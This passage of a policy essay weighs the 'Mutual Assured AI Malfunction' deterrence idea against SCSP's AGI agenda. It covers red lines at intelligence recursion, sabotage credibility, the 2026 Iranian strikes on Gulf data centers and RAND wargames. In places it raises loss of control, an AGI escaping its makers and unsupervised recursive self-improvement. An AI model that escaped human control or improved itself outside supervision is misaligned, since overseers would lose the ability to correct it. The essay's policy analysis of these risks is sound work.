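Even with good intelligence, a state would need to decide how much progress by a rival would justify an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", and sooner in some fields than in others. Delaney adds that a country could exploit this by enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war.

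Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a red line, intelligence recursion. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also use inexact words like "reasonable". They add that talks between governments could make the lines clearer over time, and that if talks failed, mild sabotage would serve as a warning.

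These comparisons help less than they seem to. A blackout is a sudden event that an attacker has to decide to cause. AI companies automate their research piece by piece for ordinary commercial reasons, and one of them could cross a rival country's red line without anyone having decided to. Courts settle what "reasonable" means, but no court can do that for the United States and China. Ambiguity may well make leaders more careful, but companies still wouldn't know which experiments to stop.

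### Whether the other side would back down

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier questioned whether the threat was believable. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He fears that two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

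The RAND critique also argued that a state that gives in to the threat loses its program, which is roughly what it would lose if it carried on and was attacked, so it may as well try. If a strategic monopoly were worth 100 times what the attempt costs, a government going by the average outcome would try unless it thought sabotage had at least a 99% chance of success. Its rivals could strengthen the deterrent by threatening more than the AI project, but that means threatening a wider war, which is harder to believe.

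Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, which would slow its research. It might switch to less risky methods if its rivals tied their threats to recursion. If it kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt any state would go that far if it expected such a response.

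The point about delay is fair, and a few years' delay may be all MAIM needs to achieve. But the "sober next steps" presumably include force, which would mean the war that critics fear. The case for MAIM then depends on whether the state making the bid would back down first, which Delaney thinks is only somewhat more likely than not.

Some critics would rather reduce mutual vulnerability than rely on it. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and would have the United States disperse and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor more resilient AI systems, modeled on the Cold War nuclear forces that let each side survive a first strike with its ability to retaliate intact. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics should not judge MAIM by this standard,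 because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They made that comparison in September 2025, but preemption had not produced a stable standoff with Iran, and the two countries were at war by the following February.

### The test of 2026

AI companies have moved closer to a recursion since the paper appeared. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the word recursion only for fully autonomous research. Anthropic had not crossed the line by their definition, so the fact that no one attacked it does not refute them. But that line would be hard to enforce, because no percentage between 26 and 100 is an obvious place to intervene, and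 supervision could become a formality while people still called it supervision. Anthropic published the estimate itself, which helps rivals trying to observe American progress, but it might stop publishing such estimates if they invited sabotage.

States attacked data centers in 2026. Iran damaged two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain in March, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack on Bahrain to April 30. Iran struck the Bahrain site again in July. By CNN's count, the two sides attacked at least five data centers, including one in Iran that the United States hit.

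In April Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing project near Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI, as a potential target. The warning is the nearest thing to a public threat of the kind MAIM describes, though Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It said it had attacked Amazon in July because the company provides cloud services to US military intelligence. Stephen N R reported in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that in late November Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened American-built data centers in the Gulf if the war resumed and spoke of causing an economic crisis worse than that of 1929.

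The attacks support the claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" that data centers are vulnerable. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. The Straits Times reported that, in response, Emirati officials now plan to spread most of their AI campus across the country, add air defenses and perhaps build some of it underground, although G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned. If other countries do the same, data centers will become less vulnerable to the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Stargate UAE is also close to an air base that hosts American troops, the reverse of what "Superintelligence Strategy" advises.

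There appears to be no publicly known case of the United States or China sabotaging the other's leading AI projects or threatening to do so. Most of what is known involves espionage, the lowest step of the ladder. American AI companies are hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. China threatened "countermeasures" in September, but against American attempts to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The same month, the head of its Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, named two American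 models as cybersecurity risks but did not accuse anyone of using them against China, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

This silence is weak evidence, because covert sabotage is supposed to stay secret and a training run that fails because of an intruder may look like one that fails by accident. Governments could also pass threats privately. But a deterred state should show some restraint, and Anthropic's figures for February and August suggest none. Mazarr gave a likelier explanation early in 2026, which is that neither government yet thinks it is about to lose decisively. China also has a less risky option than sabotage, because the weak security that makes sabotage feasible makes copying feasible too. A country that can stay a few months behind by copying has little reason to risk a war. On this evidence, MAIM did not yet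 describe relations between the two countries at the end of 2026, and the "may soon" in TIME was more accurate than the "already" in the abstract.

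## Where the deterrence paper departs from SCSP's agenda

If MAIM does not yet hold between the United States and China, both governments still have to decide what to build and how to protect it. SCSP's AGI memo and "Superintelligence Strategy" give Washington different advice on five points:

| Point | AGI memo | "Superintelligence Strategy" |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lasting US dominance | A balance in which no state has a strategic monopoly |
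| Manhattan-style programs | Several at once | None, because rivals would sabotage them |
| Attacks on AI projects | US options against hostile AGI systems | Any state may sabotage a bid for dominance, including an American one |
| Secrecy | Keep AGI technology from rivals | Keep it from terrorists, and expect superpowers to see in |
| Loss of control | No discussion | A danger to every state |

### Dominance or a balance of power

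SCSP wants the United States to dominate AGI for a century, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want no state, including the United States, to hold such a strategic monopoly.

SCSP may have meant something milder, since it also describes AGI as the next "general purpose technology that will drive economies", and a country can lead in such a technology without leaving its rivals helpless. American companies dominated commercial software for decades without giving China a reason to attack them. But a Chinese planner would read that description alongside proposals for a military AGI cluster and for ways to attack AGI systems, and could not safely assume the milder meaning.

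### The case against an AI Manhattan Project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang direct their argument at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, not at SCSP. The top recommendation in the Commission's November 2024 annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, which called the evidence for it "threadbare". SCSP's memo, which used the plural "programs", followed two months later.

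"Superintelligence Strategy" describes such a project, in which the government would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry, to send AI chips to a desert compound where leading researchers would build superintelligence. Satellites would easily find the compound. The work would also be hard to hide because many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, as so many of the best researchers are.

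China would probably not wait to see whether the project succeeded or got out of control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the proposal works only if rivals would accept permanent inferiority or a risk of extinction. A project meant to make the United States safe would instead invite attacks on its most valuable research and could start a wider conflict.

The history of the Manhattan Project mostly supports the argument in "Superintelligence Strategy". Germany and Japan did not know what was happening at Los Alamos and could not have reached it. The Soviet Union knew through its spies, but it was then an ally and used the information to build its own bomb. An American superintelligence project would have a rival that knew about it from the start and had the means to interfere.

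But the desert compound in *Superintelligence Strategy* is more extreme than the Commission's proposal. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission wanted leading AI companies to receive long-term contracts and funding. A data center built under such a contract looks like any other in satellite images. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because China does not need satellites to learn of a goal that Congress has announced.

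SCSP's proposal falls somewhere in between. It calls for programs "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications", which could mean buying what companies have already built. Several programs would also be harder to sabotage than one. But programs that answer to the president and have ambitious deadlines would look much more like a bid for dominance than ordinary purchasing does.

The danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would remain even without a Manhattan Project. China would have the same reason to fear a recursion at a private American company, and private companies are already building data centers on a scale that no government program had reached when the paper appeared. The paper's argument therefore applies to what American companies should be allowed to do as well as to what Congress should fund.

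### Who may attack whom

SCSP wants the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others have weaponized against the United States. Its examples are biological weapons platforms, autonomous cyberattack systems, and propaganda systems that rival nations aim at Americans. SCSP thinks the country organized for cyber warfare too late, even though the Reagan administration had considered both attack and defense in the 1980s, and it wants to avoid the same delay with AGI.

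Taken literally, SCSP's description allows an attack only at a later stage than MAIM does. It would not cover a Chinese project that was close to recursion but had not yet been used against anyone, which is the kind of project MAIM is meant to stop. But the word "delay" suggests that SCSP may also have had unfinished systems in mind, since it would be an odd word for stopping a weapon already in use.

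In either case, spies would have to find the systems and hackers would have to get into them in advance. SCSP's proposal could therefore supply much of the American half of MAIM. But a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, and SCSP does not propose disclosing these preparations.

SCSP lists sabotage among the threats that better cybersecurity should stop, but does not consider that China might prepare its own options for sabotaging American AI programs. "Superintelligence Strategy" assumes that China will, and asks Americans to accept it. This may be the paper's most politically difficult request, because a president would have to explain to Congress that China's ability to wreck American data centers helps to keep the peace. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in it to limit their defenses against each other's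 missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Secrecy and loss of control

SCSP wants strict export controls on AGI source code, hardware designs and training data, and tighter security in laboratories and universities. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but mainly from terrorists and criminals. They consider it implausible that an AI company could keep out a superpower's intelligence service, particularly while it employs so many foreign researchers. Strict vetting could shut out scientists the project needs, and some of them might go to work for China.

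SCSP holds that a leak shrinks the United States' lead, while Hendrycks and colleagues hold that some visibility makes war less likely. The two positions would conflict only if American security became good enough to keep Chinese intelligence from seeing what US AI companies are doing. Those companies are far from that today, so for now both positions support better security.

A larger difference is that SCSP's memo says little about loss of control. The word "controllable" occurs once, in a description of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which says it wants to build safe and controllable AGI. The memo's closest recommendation is for international cooperation on AGI security, including joint research and standards to reduce "global risks". Yet SCSP knew about the problem, since it had asked for work on misaligned AI in its "Vision" eight months earlier.

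The omission affects the rest of SCSP's argument, because if an AGI could escape its makers, building it first would not protect the United States, and China would have a legitimate interest in how carefully American companies work. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a race makes carelessness more likely, since a government may gamble if the alternative is certain defeat. They point out that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, put the highest acceptable chance of this at about three in a million. Such a limit is hard to apply to a recursion, because nobody can calculate the risk in the same way, but SCSP took the Manhattan Project as its model without proposing any limit.

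### A cluster near Washington

SCSP's most concrete proposal is a "world-class AGI cluster" on a military base in the Washington region. The president's AI czar would oversee it and a general would lead it, an arrangement modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 Covid vaccine program. SCSP argues that this site would give the government ready access to AGI applications and let the armed forces get permits and build quickly.

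The cluster does poorly by the standards of "Superintelligence Strategy". A rival could see it in satellite images and estimate its power use, but military bases are hard to inspect, so the rival would not know what the computers were doing. The Washington area also has more than six million people. A missile aimed at a data center there might look like the start of an attack on the American leadership, and the president would have minutes to decide whether it was.

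Its apparent purpose is the worst problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to tell ordinary data centers from projects that could lead to a recursion. An "AGI System" site that a general commands for "national advantage" would look like such a project even if it only summarized documents for civil servants. Military use alone can make a data center a target, as Amazon found in Bahrain in July 2026.

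The best defense of the cluster is that it would be used to apply AGI rather than invent it. SCSP writes about access to applications. A facility that only runs finished models brings a country no closer to a recursion than a commercial data center does. The United States could try to prove that this was the cluster's only use by letting inspectors check that no one was training new models there.

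Another defense draws on Frelinger and Mueller's view that more resilient AI systems would help deter conflict. A guarded base is harder to sabotage than a commercial site, though a single cluster beside the capital adds less resilience than several smaller ones far apart. The cluster would also add little to the region's exposure, since northern Virginia already has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

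The defense based on use is the better one, but it weakens the case for the location. Officials can reach a distant data center over a secure network, and a base in an empty part of Nevada would offer the same quick permits. Moving the cluster would do little harm to SCSP's plan and would address the objection about cities. Rivals would still need a way to check the cluster's purpose.

### Shared policies, and whether they restart the race

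SCSP and "Superintelligence Strategy" overlap on much of the practical policy. Both use controls on weapons of mass destruction as a model for AI. SCSP would have the government's existing counter-proliferation agencies cover AGI along with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Both also recommend that governments know where advanced chips are. In *Winning the AI Race*, a July 2025 newsletter on the White House's AI Action Plan, Bajraktari welcomed the plan's proposals to verify chip locations and close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

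"Superintelligence Strategy" seeks to keep AI from terrorists, while SCSP's controls are aimed at China. China could share an interest in the first goal, as the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but it could hardly share an interest in controls aimed at itself.

The paper and SCSP overlap most on competitiveness. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for the United States to make advanced AI chips at home, because nearly all of them come from Taiwan and a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off the supply. It also calls for a secure supply of drones, since China makes many of the parts, and for easier immigration for AI scientists. SCSP has long supported domestic chipmaking, and Bajraktari endorsed the Action Plan's support for drones and robotics. SCSP also warned, in a note to the AGI memo, that China may soon have more AI researchers and engineers than the United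 States, but its newsletter puts more weight on training Americans than on immigration.

Hendrycks and colleagues think competition is compatible with deterrence. The superpowers competed in weapons and living standards throughout the Cold War, while neither could hope to disarm the other. Similarly, a country could use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces without trying to build superintelligence.

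But chips and scientists serve both purposes. A new chip factory in Arizona protects the United States from a blockade of Taiwan, and it also supplies chips for a recursion. China cannot tell in advance which use will matter. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie had described this security dilemma a few months earlier, and the recommendations in *Superintelligence Strategy* bring some of it back. Drones are a partial exception, since having more of them does little to speed up AI research.

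The competitiveness policy revives the race, but with a limit that SCSP's agenda lacks. States may compete over factories, adoption and armies, but must not let AI recursively improve itself without supervision. How much this helps depends on whether states can recognize when that limit is crossed and believe the threat that enforces it. These are the weakest parts of MAIM. If the limit doesn't hold, the remaining strategy looks much like SCSP's in practice.

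### How officials might react to a moonshot

RAND has tested reactions to a program like the one SCSP proposed, but started by China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants play advisers to the US president, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security advisor. They first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

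The exercise is part of a larger series. By Girven's count, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. Each session lasts two hours, and together they total more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players a session.

Participants in Two Moonshots disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one favored a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. People who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

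This division resembles the one between SCSP's memo and "Superintelligence Strategy". It also suggests that what officials do may depend on the claim SCSP argued least carefully, that arriving first matters. Predd and colleagues found that belief in a first-mover advantage affected how seriously participants took options that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China in a crisis. This gives some support to the warning that a crash program would alarm a rival, since news of a Chinese one alarmed Americans. It is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would resort to sabotage if the roles were reversed.

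Participants also struggled to judge whether the American company had really reached AGI and whether China could do so within a year, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Many favored capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data. SCSP would probably approve of most of this. But if American officials struggle to evaluate an American company's claim, Chinese officials would struggle more, and MAIM depends on their judging such claims correctly.

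Two-hour exercises with no real consequences are limited evidence, and there is little other evidence. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, observed in August 2026 that AGI's effect on US-China competition had received comparatively little rigorous study.

### What SCSP and Schmidt have said since

SCSP appears not to have published a reply to "Superintelligence Strategy", although its chair co-wrote it. SCSP kept AGI as a national goal after the paper came out. In the July 2025 newsletter, Bajraktari quoted SCSP's advice to the White House that its AI plan should culminate in "prosperous and secure" AGI, and called that objective necessary. In a statement the same month, SCSP (2025) praised the finished plan as a critical part of winning the "techno-economic competition" of the century.

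Bajraktari's account of the plan includes no Manhattan-style AGI program, and he did not complain about its absence. He mentioned the plan's support for research on interpreting and controlling AI, which the January memo did not cover, but presented it as part of building secure systems for the government. He also welcomed data centers hardened against hostile states, without mentioning the concern in "Superintelligence Strategy" that too much protection could alarm a rival.

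SCSP's attention then moved elsewhere. None of the titles in SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists its newsletter posts for the year up to late July, mentions superintelligence or MAIM. Titles are only a rough guide, and a post on OpenAI's proposed framework for AI and international security may well have discussed both. Many other posts concern Taiwan, Iran, quantum computing and robotics. Several cover the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI for scientific discovery, which is unrelated to Kissinger's book. President Trump's order creating the program in November 2025 compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the program does not aim to reach AGI first. By October 2026 SCSP was running national commissions on robotics and quantum technology.

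Schmidt continued to make the sabotage argument at the TED conference in April 2025. He described a country that was six months behind in a race for superintelligence and could never catch up. It might steal the leader's code, tamper with its models or, eventually, bomb its data centers. He said that people in nuclear-armed states were already discussing such steps.

That August, he and Selina Xu, who works with him on China and technology, took a different line in The New York Times, arguing that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on superhuman AI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. This argument is hard to reconcile with a crash program for AGI, and SCSP itself later turned toward adoption. It also makes superintelligence sound less imminent than his TED talk did.

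At SCSP's AI+ Expo in May 2026, Schmidt said the United States and China were within six months of each other in AI. SCSP has always treated a shrinking lead as a reason to hurry. Under the reasoning in "Superintelligence Strategy", a shrinking lead could reassure China, because it has less to fear from a rival it has nearly caught. That would not hold if an intelligence recursion were close enough to turn a six-month lead into a permanent one, an exception Schmidt had made at TED a year earlier.
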